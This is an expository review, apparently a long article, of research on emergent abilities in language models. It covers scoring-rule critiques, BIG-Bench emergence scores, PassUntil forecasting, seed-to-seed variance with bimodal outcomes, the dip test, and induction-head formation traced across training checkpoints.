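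They explain this by the model's limited capacity. Total loss falls most when the model uses each bit of capacity where it reduces loss the most. In a small model, learning common patterns in web text reduces loss more than storing any biography would. A larger model has capacity left after learning the most valuable patterns. At some size, using that capacity for biographies reduces loss more than learning further patterns, so the model starts to store biographies in large numbers.

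This is good evidence against the premise that loss always falls smoothly on the task in question, but weaker evidence about how sudden the change is. In the small models, the rise spans at least 15 percentage points of the biographies' share. The 410-million-parameter models went from near zero at a 30% share to 80% at a 40% share, but Gu and colleagues tested no shares in between, so the rise could have been a jump or a steep slope.

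### When token errors are not independent

Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that token errors aren't independent, which can make a large difference to the exact-match score. Suppose that each token of a five-token answer is right 80% of the time. If the errors are independent, the score is 33%. If they always occur together in the same answers, the score is 80%. If no answer contains more than one error, every answer contains exactly one, and the score is zero.

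The same error rate per token can therefore produce any exact-match score from 0 to 80%. If errors became concentrated in fewer answers as models grew, exact match would rise even if *p* stayed the same. If every wrong answer had all its tokens wrong, exact match would equal *p*, so the two would jump together.

*Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) gives a reason to doubt the formula for long outputs. If every token had a 1% chance of error, a 100-token answer would be right only 37% of the time, and several pages of text would almost never be coherent, yet current models routinely write coherent text of that length. The paper argues that most errors occur at a few key tokens. If so, the exponent should be closer to the number of key tokens than to the length of the answer.

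*AI-rithmetic* (2026) found that GPT-5 adds long numbers significantly more accurately when their digit count is a multiple of three, because its tokens hold three digits each. A fixed *p* would instead make accuracy fall steadily with length. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) proposes another formula, based on the idea that a model's attention becomes imprecise when a task involves many similar tokens. The formula matched the measured error rates in several cases.

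These results are stronger evidence against the exact formula than against the general argument. When Schaeffer and colleagues varied answer length, GPT-3's accuracy fell roughly as *p*^*L* predicts. Exact match also hides some partial progress whenever errors are spread over different answers, even if they aren't fully independent.

### Rescoring the same answers

To test the effect of the scoring rule, Schaeffer and colleagues collected answers from the four public GPT-3 models on two tasks, multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit numbers. Under exact match, the models seemed to acquire the ability suddenly when the answer had four or five digits. The researchers then scored the same answers by token edit distance, which counts the tokens one must add, delete or replace to correct an answer. On that measure the models improved steadily, so the difference came entirely from the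 scoring.

Schaeffer and colleagues also created jumps on purpose in image models, where they knew of no earlier reports of any. One experiment used autoencoders, networks that compress an image and then rebuild it. As the networks grew, their average error fell smoothly. But when the researchers counted only images rebuilt with an error below a strict cut-off, the ability to rebuild images seemed to appear suddenly. This shows that a scoring rule can produce a jump, though each reported case in language models still needs its own test.

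Critics object that edit distance is a poor measure of arithmetic. Berti and colleagues give the example of 4237 plus 5487, which is 9724. An answer of 2724 has only one wrong digit but is off by 7,000. Wei argues that someone who asks for 15 plus 23 wants 38, and that giving partial credit for 37 doesn't help test whether a model can add.

The two sides are partly answering different questions. Edit distance can show whether the models' answers changed suddenly, while exact match shows whether the usefulness of those answers changed suddenly. Usefulness matters more for a dangerous ability, because a program for breaking into a computer does no damage if one wrong token stops it from running. An assessor needs to know when such programs begin to work, and a smoother score would still help if it gave advance warning. Wei accepts this, but had seen no substantial evidence that smooth scores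 could predict exact match or multiple-choice accuracy.

### When a smooth score measures something else

For multiple-choice questions, Schaeffer and colleagues used the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the probabilities a model gives to the options and the correct values (1 for the right option and 0 for the others). A lower score is better. When they used it to rescore tasks on which Google's LaMDA models had shown a jump in accuracy, the jump disappeared.

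Du, Zeng and colleagues point out in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) that the Brier score can improve without the model learning anything about the task. Suppose the right answer is equally likely to be any of four options. A model that always puts all its probability on the first option has an average Brier score of 1.5, and one that always divides it equally scores a better 0.75, though neither uses the question. Du and colleagues estimated what guessing would score on four of the LaMDA tasks and concluded that only the largest model did better. They had to assume how the original paper had scaled its scores, so their objection is plausible but unproven.

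The probability of the right answer can mislead in the same way. A model that learns only that exam answers are single letters from A to D will raise the right letter's probability to about 25%. This lowers the loss on the right answer, but the model still can't answer the questions.

Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, found a related problem in forecasting multiple-choice scores. They studied five model families on 12 benchmarks and traced each step of the calculation from the loss on a question's right answer to the final mark. On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, the log-probability of the right answer had a correlation above 0.75 with training computation for about 90% of questions. That share fell to 40% after they divided the right answer's probability by the total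 probability of all the listed options. Converting the result into accuracy weakened the relationship further.

Accuracy on a multiple-choice question depends on the probabilities of the wrong options as well as the right one, so a forecast of accuracy has to predict both. If the probability of the right answer rises from 2% to 4% while that of a wrong option rises from 1% to 5%, the model goes from right to wrong even though the smooth score doubles. In the 2024 paper, the Brier score didn't restore predictability, which limits how far the LaMDA result can help with forecasting.

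### A flat stretch followed by a rise

Du and colleagues also tested whether continuous scores remove the apparent jumps. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens and evaluated checkpoints about 43 billion tokens apart, or roughly 60 to 70 per model. They then plotted each benchmark score against the model's training loss instead of its size. The points from all three models fell on nearly the same curve, so a small model did about as well as a large one with the same loss.

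Eight of the 12 benchmarks improved from the start. The other four, two sets of exam questions and two sets of math word problems, stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2. Du and colleagues repeated the analysis of the exam questions with the probability of the right answer and with the Brier score, counting only Brier scores below 0.75 as better than guessing, and still found the turning point.

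Du's paper says that performance "gradually climbs" beyond this point, although Berti and colleagues describe the improvement as abrupt. The result therefore supports only part of the original claim about emergence. The ability was unpredictable in the sense that someone extrapolating from checkpoints with a loss above 2.2 would have predicted no progress, but the progress wasn't especially sudden once it began. The threshold also can't be applied to other models, because the loss depends on the training text and on how a model divides it into tokens.

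Wei makes a similar concession to critics who say researchers test too few model sizes. With enough sizes, Wei says, the curve might well be smooth, but researchers still couldn't predict the rise from the flat part. Wei notes that OpenAI could predict GPT-4's loss from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computation, whereas nobody could predict some abilities even from models trained with half as much.

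### The BIG-Bench emergence score

Schaeffer and colleagues also looked for a pattern across BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks with published results for several model families. If jumps come from the scoring rule, they should appear mainly under certain rules, whatever the task or model.

To find candidates, they used a formula from the BIG-Bench project itself. With models in order of size, and *y* standing for their scores,

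emergence score = ±(highest *y* − lowest *y*) / √(median of the squared differences between neighbours).

The sign is positive if the best-scoring model is larger than the worst-scoring one. The denominator is roughly the typical change in score from one model to the next, so a high value means that the total rise was much larger than that.

At most 5 of the 39 scoring rules showed possible emergence by this measure. Schaeffer and colleagues also used a list of emergent abilities that Wei had compiled by hand. Two rules, exact match and multiple-choice accuracy, accounted for more than 92% of the cases on it. This is what we would expect if their argument is right, but the figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often BIG-Bench tasks use those two rules. If nearly all of them do, 92% would be unremarkable. Schaeffer and colleagues partly answer this by noting that BIG-Bench often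 scores the same task in several ways, and that the other scores mostly showed no jump.

The emergence score also depends on how many models researchers tested. If performance rises in a straight line across *n* evenly spaced models, the emergence score is *n* − 1, because the whole rise is *n* − 1 equal steps. Four models therefore give 3, and 102 give 101. According to Berti and colleagues, Schaeffer's team counted a case as emergent if its emergence score was above 100. Berti's team considers that threshold too strict, because four models scoring 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would have an emergence score of only 8.5.

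The published GPT-3 addition results show the effect of adding models.

| Task | Emergence score, four public sizes | Emergence score, all eight sizes |
|---|---|---|
| Two-digit addition | 13 | 33 |
| Three-digit addition | 228 | 321 |

Adding the missing model sizes makes two-digit addition look more gradual, but its emergence score more than doubles, because most of the added models lie on the flat part of the curve and make the typical step smaller. A fixed cut-off therefore can't fairly compare model families that were tested at different numbers of sizes. A small test can also distort the emergence score, because if several small models all get exactly zero, the typical step may be zero too, which makes the score infinite.

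A few results are also likely to look emergent by chance, because there are so many to search. Schaeffer and colleagues count at least 220 tasks, about 40 scoring rules and about 10 model families, which would make some 88,000 combinations if every rule applied to every task.

### More questions or more attempts

When Schaeffer and colleagues tested the GPT-3 models on more arithmetic questions, every model scored above chance, so the earlier tests had been too short to detect what the smaller models could do.

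They also concluded that accuracy improved smoothly with size. Berti and colleagues object that the graph uses a logarithmic vertical axis, on which a rise from 10% to 100% takes up as much space as one from 0.1% to 1%. The retest also included only four models, so it couldn't show what happens between the two largest. It therefore supports the explanation based on small tests but doesn't test the one based on too few large models.

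Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, kept the same questions and gave the model more attempts at each. Their method, PassUntil, draws random answers to a question until *r* of them are correct. If that takes *K* attempts, the estimated success rate is

*r*/*K*.

If a model first succeeds on attempt 20,000, its estimated success rate is 0.005%, whereas an ordinary test would almost certainly record zero. Hu and colleagues usually stopped after one or two successes and set a limit of about 100,000 attempts. A question with a true success rate of 1 in 100,000 still has a 37% chance of reaching that limit without a success.

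Stopping so early also overestimates low rates on average, because a lucky early success produces a very large estimate. If the true rate is 1 in 1,000, stopping at the first success gives an average estimate of about 7 in 1,000, and stopping at the second gives about 2 in 1,000. Averaging over more questions doesn't remove this bias. Using (*r* − 1)/(*K* − 1) instead removes it but requires at least two successes per question and no limit on attempts.

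PassUntil also doesn't work on tasks where guessing often succeeds. On a four-option question, random guessing takes four attempts on average to pass.

### Predicting the next model from rare successes

Hu and colleagues used PassUntil to forecast the performance of a 2.4-billion-parameter model from smaller ones with 0.03 to 1.5 billion parameters. They assumed, as Schaeffer and colleagues had, that accuracy follows

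accuracy = e^(−*cN*^(−*a*)),

where *c* now also reflects the length of the answer. They fitted this curve to each question separately, using the loss on the right answer for questions with too few successes, and then averaged the results.

| Task | Predicted | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (writing code), first model series | 5.987% | 5.990% |
| HumanEval, second model series | 4.402% | 4.279% |
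| Date Understanding | 0.352% | 0.346% |
| Emoji Movie (naming a film from emojis) | 0.311% | 0.261% |

The paper's abstract highlights the first result, where the prediction was off by only 0.05% of the measured value. The Emoji Movie prediction was 19% too high, but still useful for a task often cited as emergent, on which an ordinary test would have found almost nothing. However, the target model was only 1.6 times as large as the largest model used for the forecast, so this is weak evidence about predictions for much larger models.

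Some tasks didn't follow the formula. Hu and colleagues tested eight tasks in which a model has to pick up an unusual pattern from examples in the prompt. On five of them, performance improved faster as the models grew than any single power law allows, and they call this accelerated emergence. On the other three, the smallest models sometimes had no successes, so the shape of the curve was unclear.

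If each step of a task follows its own power law, the need to get many steps right can't explain the acceleration. Hu and colleagues prove that progress on the combined task then slows relative to a single power law, because the easy steps improve first and the hardest one eventually limits performance. They suggest instead that a model may contain several mechanisms for the same task, and that a faster-improving one takes over as the model grows. Their curves fit this idea well, but they acknowledge that they haven't tested whether such mechanisms exist.

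The GPT-3 results for three-digit addition show how hard it can be to tell the two cases apart. A curve of this form through the scores at 6.7 billion parameters (0.9%) and 175 billion (80.4%) predicts 8.0% at 13 billion, close to the actual 8.4%. In that range, the jump is what a smoothly falling loss would produce. But the same curve predicts less than 0.01% at 2.7 billion parameters, where the actual score was 0.75%. Lucky guesses could explain the difference if the model knew roughly how large the answer should be. If they don't, progress sped up after 6.7 billion parameters, and this would be another case of accelerated emergence.

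### Does a jump show emergence at all?

Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) argue in *Large Language Models and Emergence* that a performance curve, whether smooth or sharp, cannot show whether an ability is emergent. In physics and biology, a system shows emergence when its parts become organised so that people can predict its behaviour from a much simpler description, whether or not the change is sudden. For example, engineers can use water's pressure and density to predict how it flows, without following each molecule.

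To show emergence in a language model, researchers would have to find simpler variables of this kind inside the network and show that they account for the ability. Krakauer and colleagues discuss OthelloGPT, a network trained only on lists of legal moves in the board game Othello, which formed an internal representation of the board. They consider it a possible example but find the evidence incomplete. They also point out that a computer program may work only after its last piece is in place, and they wouldn't call the resulting jump in performance emergent.

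Their argument shows that both sides have used the word more loosely than other sciences do. The argument matters less for forecasting, because a developer would want to know that a dangerous program was about to gain its last piece, whatever that change is called. Berti and colleagues adopt the stricter standard and note that most of the 137 abilities on the original list have not been tested against it.

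### The dispute in 2026

The two sides of the "mirage" debate partly agree. Schaeffer and colleagues wrote in 2023 that language models may well have emergent abilities, and that their criticism applied to some of the reported cases. Wei accepted that some jumps disappear under another score. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of models, concludes that the scoring rule explains only some cases, because researchers have also seen sharp transitions in continuous scores and in models' internal representations during single training runs. According to the review, researchers do not yet know which changes in behaviour reflect a real change inside the model.

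Research has since shifted towards how predictable particular scores are. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reanalysed published results and found that task performance, suitably transformed, closely followed a linear trend in only 39% of cases. Apparently harmless changes to an experiment could completely alter the trend. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) concludes that choosing the score carefully reduces such irregularities but doesn't eliminate them.

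Easier predictions have been more successful. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes DataDecide, a project that used small models to choose between training datasets for a larger one. With continuous scores, this method picked the better dataset more than 80% of the time on several benchmarks, using 0.01% of the larger model's computation. This is easier than predicting how well the larger model will do, or when it will first succeed at a task, because it only requires ranking the datasets.

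*From Approximation to Emergence* recommends testing an apparent jump by using a continuous score, separating easy questions from hard ones, varying the prompts and removing solved examples from them. It also suggests looking inside the model for changes that come before the jump. A jump that survives all these checks is better evidence of a real change, though the checks can't replace data from model sizes that nobody trained.

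## Why one training run per model size can mislead

A curve that compares model sizes covers few sizes and usually has only one training run, with one random seed, at each. Training models at more sizes would fill in the curve, but it wouldn't show how much results vary between seeds at the same size.

### Success and failure on longer problems

In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, revised in February 2026, Zhao, Qin and colleagues trained small language models from scratch on two tasks, using hundreds of random seeds at each model size. In the counting task, the model receives two numbers, such as 5 and 9, and must write every number from the first to the second. In the addition task, it writes the digits of the sum in reverse order, with markers in the text that help it line up the digits.

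The researchers then tested the models on longer problems than any in training. The counting models had trained on sequences of up to 30 numbers and were tested on sequences of 60. The addition models had trained on up to 35 digits and were tested on 40. The researchers used 250 seeds per model size for counting and 200 for addition. The sizes differed either in the number of layers or in width, meaning the number of attention heads (the components that fetch information from earlier tokens) per layer.

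At many sizes the results formed two clusters, one of runs that could handle the longer problems and one of runs that mostly failed. Small tests can't explain the split, because each addition model answered 64,000 problems, so luck in the choice of problems would move its score by less than half a percentage point.

Zhao and colleagues also drew a separate curve for each seed number, as if a developer had used that seed at every model size. On the counting task, the curve for seed 93 stays low and then jumps, while the curve for seed 205 rises almost in a straight line, even though the training data and settings were the same. The jump occurs where the run at one size comes from the failing cluster and the run at the next size comes from the successful one.

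These two seeds are extremes, chosen from 250 using the BIG-Bench emergence score and a similar measure of how straight a curve is. They show the kinds of curve that chance can produce, but not how common those curves are. A seed number also has no consistent meaning across model sizes, because a larger model uses the random numbers differently, so each curve is in effect made up of one random draw per size.

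### Why the most common result jumps

On a hypothetical task, a failed training run scores 0% and a successful one scores 90%. Across four increasing model sizes, the chance of success rises from 20% to 45%, 55% and then 80%.

| Model | Chance of success | Most common score | Average score | Chance of being the first to succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 20% | 0% | 18% | 20% |
| Second | 45% | 0% | 40.5% | 36% |
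| Third | 55% | 90% | 49.5% | 24% |
| Largest | 80% | 90% | 72% | 16% |

The most common score jumps from 0 to 90% between the second and third models, while the average rises by only 9 points, its smallest increase. The average changes in proportion to the chance of success, but the most common score changes only when that chance passes one half.

The last column assumes one run per size. A developer who trained these four models would have a 51% chance of seeing a clean jump, with every model below some size failing and every model above it succeeding. The probabilities of the jump falling in each of the three gaps between sizes are 16%, 19% and 16%. In another 41% of cases, some model would fail even though a smaller one had succeeded. In the remaining 8%, all four would fail or all four would succeed.

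In the real addition results, too, the most common accuracy jumps at a certain width or depth, while the average rises more smoothly. The share of runs above 20% accuracy and the average score of those runs also rise gradually, except between two and three layers.

Zhao and colleagues say that a single run, or the average of a few, will probably be close to the most common result. This is true when one outcome is much more common than the others. But at the two middle sizes in the example, a single run would miss the most common result 45% of the time, and the average of a few runs would often fall between the clusters, where no individual run scores.

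Averages over many runs can mislead too. On the counting task, average accuracy fell and then rose as the models got wider. Among successful runs, accuracy rose with width throughout, but fewer runs succeeded at middle widths. Someone who saw only the average might conclude that wider models count less well.

### The smallest size that can succeed

The chance of success does not rise smoothly all the way from zero. In the addition task, no run succeeded at the smallest sizes, and then a separate cluster of highly successful runs appeared at three layers, or at two attention heads per layer. The two clusters were far apart as soon as the second appeared, although Zhao and colleagues had thought that some failing runs might first improve and gradually split off.

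They interpret this point as the minimum capacity the task requires. Results from single-layer counting models support this interpretation. At every width tested, these models were nearly perfect on sequences as long as those in training, but none could handle longer ones.

The minimum capacity can be well below the size at which most runs succeed, and a single-run curve is most likely to jump at the larger size. If the smallest model in the invented example is the smallest that can learn the task, a developer who trains it once still has an 80% chance of seeing it fail. One failed run doesn't show that models of that size can't learn the task.

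The minimum is less certain than the clusters. If 200 runs all fail, the true success rate could still be about 1.5%, so a model slightly below the apparent minimum might occasionally succeed. A model also can't have between two and three layers, so nobody can test how abrupt the change is between those sizes.

### Why larger models may be luckier

Edelman, Goel and colleagues (2023), in *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning*, had already found that the share of successful runs rises with a network's width. They used a puzzle in which a few of many switches control a light, and flipping any one of those few always changes it. The network sees random settings of all the switches and has to learn which ones matter. They trained 50 networks for each combination of width and amount of data, and found that more data could also make success more likely.

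They explain the effect of width as a parallel search. Each neuron starts with random values, and a few happen to start where they can find the right switches from little data. In a simplified version, each neuron has a chance *q* of being one of these, and one is enough. A network with *r* neurons then succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − *q*)^*r*,

the same formula as for finding a rare species in *r* rock samples. If *q* is 0.1%, networks with 220, 600, 800 and 1,600 neurons succeed 20%, 45%, 55% and 80% of the time, as in the invented example. Nothing special happens between 600 and 800 neurons, yet the most common outcome changes from failure to success.

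Baherwani and colleagues suggest that attention heads search in parallel in much the same way. On two artificial tasks, their models reached a lower final loss with more heads. But the counting results show that extra width can make success less likely, so parallel search can't be the whole explanation.

### Two clusters in a language model

Training a large language model hundreds of times would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues simulated separate runs. They took Qwen2.5-0.5B, an already trained model with about 500 million parameters, and replaced its final attention layer and output layer with random values. They then trained the whole model further on mixtures of news text and questions from MMLU, a large set of four-option exam questions, using 80 random seeds for each mixture.

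When MMLU questions made up 5% of the mixture, most runs scored close to 0%. At 10%, the runs formed two clusters, one near 0% and the other at 25% or above. Above 20%, all 80 runs scored around 25% or higher. Guessing would earn 25%, so a score near zero means the model didn't give valid answers. The clusters therefore mainly separate runs that had learned the answer format from runs that hadn't, though some of the better runs had also recovered some knowledge.

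With the 10% mixture, the larger Qwen2.5-1.5B scored about 25% or higher on every run. This fits the idea that size makes success more reliable, but the larger model was trained for five passes over its data and the smaller one for only two, so size may not be the only reason.

An all-or-nothing score can split one broad cluster into two, so Zhao and colleagues repeated the analysis using the loss on the right answer. The runs with the 10% mixture still formed more than one cluster, and the weak runs at 5% formed clusters that had not shown up in accuracy. But the loss on the training text formed one smooth peak across the 80 seeds, so a developer watching only that loss would have had no sign that the runs differed.

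### The dip test

To check that the clusters hadn't arisen by chance in 80 runs, Zhao and colleagues used the dip test, which Hartigan and Hartigan (1985) introduced in *The Dip Test of Unimodality*. The test starts from a curve that gives, for each score, the share of runs at or below it. If the scores have a single peak, the curve gets steeper up to the peak and flatter after it. Two clusters produce a flat stretch between two steep ones. The dip is the largest vertical gap between the observed curve and the closest curve that single-peaked scores could produce. Two equal, tight and well-separated clusters give a dip of about 0.25, the highest possible value.

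The *p*-value is the chance of getting a dip at least that large from a sample of the same size drawn from a uniform distribution. Hartigan and Hartigan chose this distribution because, in large samples, it is the single-peaked shape most likely to give a large dip by chance. For the losses at 10% MMLU, *p* was below 0.001.

A low *p*-value is evidence against a single peak, but it doesn't give the number of clusters or show that the departure from a single peak matters. *Z-Dip* (Di Martino, Cinelli and Cerqueti, 2025) points out that the test can reject a single peak in a very large sample because of trivial irregularities. *Handicap principle implies emergence of dimorphic mating displays* (2015), which looked for two types of ornament within animal species, calls the test excessively conservative in small samples. Testing 80 runs is reasonable, but a test on ten could easily miss two real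 clusters.

### Two grammars from the same data

Zhao and colleagues also trained small models from scratch to turn statements into questions. For "The dog who can't swim will bark", the correct rule moves the main verb's auxiliary to the front and gives "Will the dog who can't swim bark?" A simpler rule moves the first auxiliary and gives "Can't the dog who swim will bark?" Every question in the training data fitted both rules, but other sentences in the data favoured one rule or the other. The test used only sentences for which the two rules give different questions, so a model scores 100% if it always follows the correct rule and 0% if it always follows the simpler one.

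When 90% of those other sentences favoured the correct rule, three-layer models formed one cluster around 70% because they followed neither rule consistently. Most six-layer models scored 100%, but some scored 0%, so an unlucky large model did much worse than a typical small one. The two clusters again remained when performance was measured by loss, and the dip test was significant.

These results count against the claim that jumps come only from the scoring rule. On these tasks, some runs learn a skill or rule that other runs at the same model size don't, and a smoother score doesn't remove the difference. The results also count against treating the model size at which a jump appears as the size the skill requires. That size depends partly on luck, so another developer who repeated the same training could see the jump at a different size.

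How often this affects ordinary large models is uncertain. Counting, adding and forming questions are toy tasks, and the Qwen runs shared nearly all of their training. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) found that models disagree less the longer they train together before separating, so the Qwen experiment could understate the differences between fully separate runs. It could also overstate them, because normal training never requires a model to recover from randomised layers.

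### Suites with several seeds

Some research groups have released models trained from scratch with several seeds. Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, extended the Pythia suite to ten runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Average benchmark accuracy was generally consistent across seeds. They found only two runs more than two standard deviations from the average for their size, both at 410 million parameters. The loss spiked in both, so they look more like faulty training runs than runs that failed to learn one particular skill.

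This is only weak evidence against clusters, because the two-standard-deviation rule is suited to finding isolated outliers. If three of ten runs scored zero and the other seven got the same higher score, the failures would be only about 1.5 standard deviations below the average, and the rule would flag none of them. On four of the eight benchmarks, models of every size performed at chance, so there were no successful runs to compare with failed ones. Seeds with similar average scores also gave different answers. On two sets of science questions, agreement between seeds settled at about 0.5, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

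Baherwani and colleagues tested narrower skills on Pythia models of the same sizes and came closer to replicating the result. Four tasks showed the same trend, including digit copying, which only some of the smaller models failed, and working out who receives something in a sentence. At each of the two largest sizes, digit copying succeeded ten times out of ten, but that is still compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate as low as 69%. Each task was also a single prompt that a model either passes or fails, so the results always fall into two groups. The jump in the probability of the right token is better evidence for a sharp difference, although none of these models had more than a billion parameters.

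In *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024) trained ten 7-billion-parameter models that differed only in their starting values. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings for short passages, the final scores averaged 70.1% with a standard deviation of 0.12 points. But on MMLU in its usual format, the models were still close to guessing when training stopped at 210 billion tokens. In a separate 13-billion-parameter run, MMLU scores jumped at around 800 billion tokens, on both accuracy and a continuous measure. The ten-model experiment therefore probably ended too early to show whether starting values affect scores on MMLU, the benchmark where a jump was most likely.

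Smaller models trained for less time gave less stable results. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports large differences in benchmark accuracy among eight models with 1.3 billion parameters, each trained on 100 billion tokens. Substantial differences remained when the data order was fixed and only the starting values varied.

Differences between seeds shrink with model size, but slowly. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured how much models trained from different seeds disagree when predicting the next token. In the Pythia family, disagreement scaled as the number of parameters to the power −0.138, so models ten times larger disagree only about 27% less. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) found in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* that larger models' predictions converge again across seeds late in training, while smaller models' predictions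 never do. Both studies average over ordinary text, so a skill that half the runs lack could have almost no effect on their figures.

Looking for clusters directly takes many runs, especially where success is about as likely as failure. In the invented example, the success rate rises from 45% to 55% between the two middle sizes. With ten runs at each size, the smaller model would still have more successes a quarter of the time, and detecting the rise reliably would take nearly 400 runs per size. Zhao and colleagues could train hundreds of addition models because each took at most six hours on one processor, but Madaan and colleagues used 2.1 trillion tokens for just ten runs.

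Most researchers therefore still train one model per setting. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) did so because its experiments with 3-billion-parameter models alone used about 1.07 trillion tokens. It added two seeds for the setting that mattered most to its conclusions, and the main effects on benchmark scores had the same direction in all three runs. Three seeds are a useful check on an average effect, but they can miss occasional failures. If one run in five fails to learn a skill, all three runs will still learn it about half the time.

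## What closely spaced checkpoints have shown

Most of the curves in the 2022 debate compare finished models. For a few abilities, researchers have instead tracked single training runs closely enough to put an upper bound on how long the change took, and in some cases to see what changed inside the model.

### Induction heads

The best-known example comes from *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage et al., 2022), which describes an abrupt change early in training. An induction head is an attention head that continues a repeated pattern. If "Captain Ahab" occurred earlier in a text and the latest word is "Captain", the head raises the probability of "Ahab". It relies on a previous-token head in an earlier layer, which marks each token with the token before it, so "Ahab" is marked with "Captain". The induction head then attends to a token whose mark matches the current word.

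According to *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (Kendiukhov, 2025), Olsson's group studied 34 models, and every one with more than one layer went through the change. The score measured how much better a model predicts tokens late in a text than early in it. It was below 0.15 nats (the unit of loss when using natural logarithms) before the change and about 0.4 nats afterwards, whatever the model's size. This means that context raised the right token's probability by at most 16% before the change and by about 49% after it. Later papers disagree about when in training this happened. Kendiukhov puts the change at 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, while *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* gives 1 to 3 billion for the same work.

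The public Pythia checkpoints narrow down when the ability to copy a repeated sequence appears in one model family. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, tested models on random sequences that occur twice in a row and measured the copy advantage, which is how much the repetition helps the model predict the sequence. The copy advantage was 0.02 nats at 1.07 billion training tokens and 9.7 nats at the next checkpoint, about 2.1 billion tokens. At 9.7 nats, repetition multiplies the right token's probability by about 16,000. Howe ran the same test on two generations of OLMo, a family from the Allen Institute for AI, and counted the ability as present from 2 nats.

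| Models | Last checkpoint below 2 nats | First checkpoint above 2 nats | Checkpoint gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 70 to 410 million parameters | 1.07 billion tokens | 2.1 billion | 1.0 billion |
| OLMo | 8 billion | 12 billion | 4 billion |
| OLMo-2 | 1 billion | 21 billion | 20 billion |

In Pythia, almost the whole rise happens between steps 512 and 1,000, which is 0.3% of the run. In OLMo-2, the rise could have taken nearly 20 times as many tokens and still looked like a single jump. The first OLMo generation had already reached 0.71 nats at 8 billion tokens, so its rise began before the gap between checkpoints in which it crossed the threshold.

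### Predicting when they form

*Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* examines what determines when induction heads form. Its main experiments used models of 50 to 350 million parameters, each trained on a billion tokens, with 30 checkpoints saved per model. The checkpoints were a million tokens apart up to 10 million tokens, 10 million apart up to 100 million, and 100 million apart after that. The prefix-matching score also uses a random sequence that occurs twice. It measures the average attention a head gives, during the repeat, to the token that followed the current one the first time.

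The onset is the first bend in the paper's three-line fit to this score. Across 35 models, including six Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion parameters, the onset closely followed

steps to onset = 574,000 / (*B*^0.37 × *C*^0.62),

where *B* is the number of sequences in a batch and *C* the number of tokens in a sequence. Doubling the batch size brings the onset forward by 23% in steps but, since each step then uses twice as much text, delays it by 55% in tokens. Model size made no detectable difference.

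The correlation between predicted and observed onsets was 0.986, but the settings covered several orders of magnitude, so the correlation could be high even if individual predictions were well off. The formula predicts an onset at about step 390 for Pythia, but Howe found almost no induction at step 512. The paper also assumed that OLMo's first checkpoint, at 4 billion tokens, would come after the change, whereas Howe's test places the change between 8 and 12 billion tokens. The paper and Howe use different scores, which may explain part of the disagreement.

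The finding about model size has a similar limit. All the Pythia models that Howe tested changed between the same two checkpoints, so a difference of a few hundred steps between sizes would not show up. The models trained for the paper have more closely spaced checkpoints, but their sizes span only a sevenfold range.

The same experiments show that how suddenly induction appears depends partly on how often token pairs repeat in the training text. At a constant sequence length, increasing the number of sequences with a repeated pair of tokens changed only the slope of the rise, making it steeper. Shorter sequences made the rise later and shallower, and models trained on sequences of 16 tokens or fewer never formed induction heads. Changing the batch size moved the onset without consistently altering the slope. The slopes are rough estimates, though, because each gap between checkpoints after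 the first 10 million tokens is at least a tenth as long as all the training before it.

### Jumps between two Pythia checkpoints

Induction heads form so early that they fall in the part of the Pythia schedule with the closest checkpoints. Baherwani and colleagues looked at skills that can appear much later, where the gap is 1,000 steps. They tested the Pythia models that have ten seeds per size on four tasks:

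- copying the last item of a repeated string of digits
- completing a word that occurred earlier in the text, such as "tion" after "atten"
- continuing a numbered list
- naming the person who receives something in a sentence about two people

On all four tasks, the average onset came earlier in larger models, but at a given size it varied widely with the seed.

The score was the probability of the right token, which has no threshold that could create a jump. *Why Language Model Capabilities Emerge Randomly* (2026), an online summary of the study, describes the digit task in one 410-million-parameter run. The probability stayed near zero for most of training and then rose very quickly to about 0.6. However, a plot of probability hides changes near zero, and it would look just as flat if the probability had first climbed from one in a million to one in a thousand.

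The 1,000-step gap between checkpoints gives only an upper limit on how long the rise took. Baherwani and colleagues came closer to measuring it when they trained new models with 160 million parameters and tested them every ten steps, or about 20 million tokens. They wanted to know whether brief training on artificial data makes skills appear earlier, so they reported when each rise began but not how long it took. Skill at the digit task, which had shown the clearest jump, didn't appear in any of these runs within 5,000 steps.

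### Moving attention patterns to an earlier checkpoint

Baherwani and colleagues also looked for what had changed between the two checkpoints on either side of a jump. They ran a prompt through the later checkpoint and recorded each head's attention pattern, the set of weights that determines how much the head takes from each earlier token. They then ran the same prompt through the earlier checkpoint, replaced one head's pattern with the recorded one, and measured how much the probability of the right token rose. After doing this for each head in turn, they replaced the patterns of the 16 heads with the largest effect all at once. For comparison, a Pythia model with 410 million parameters has 384 heads.

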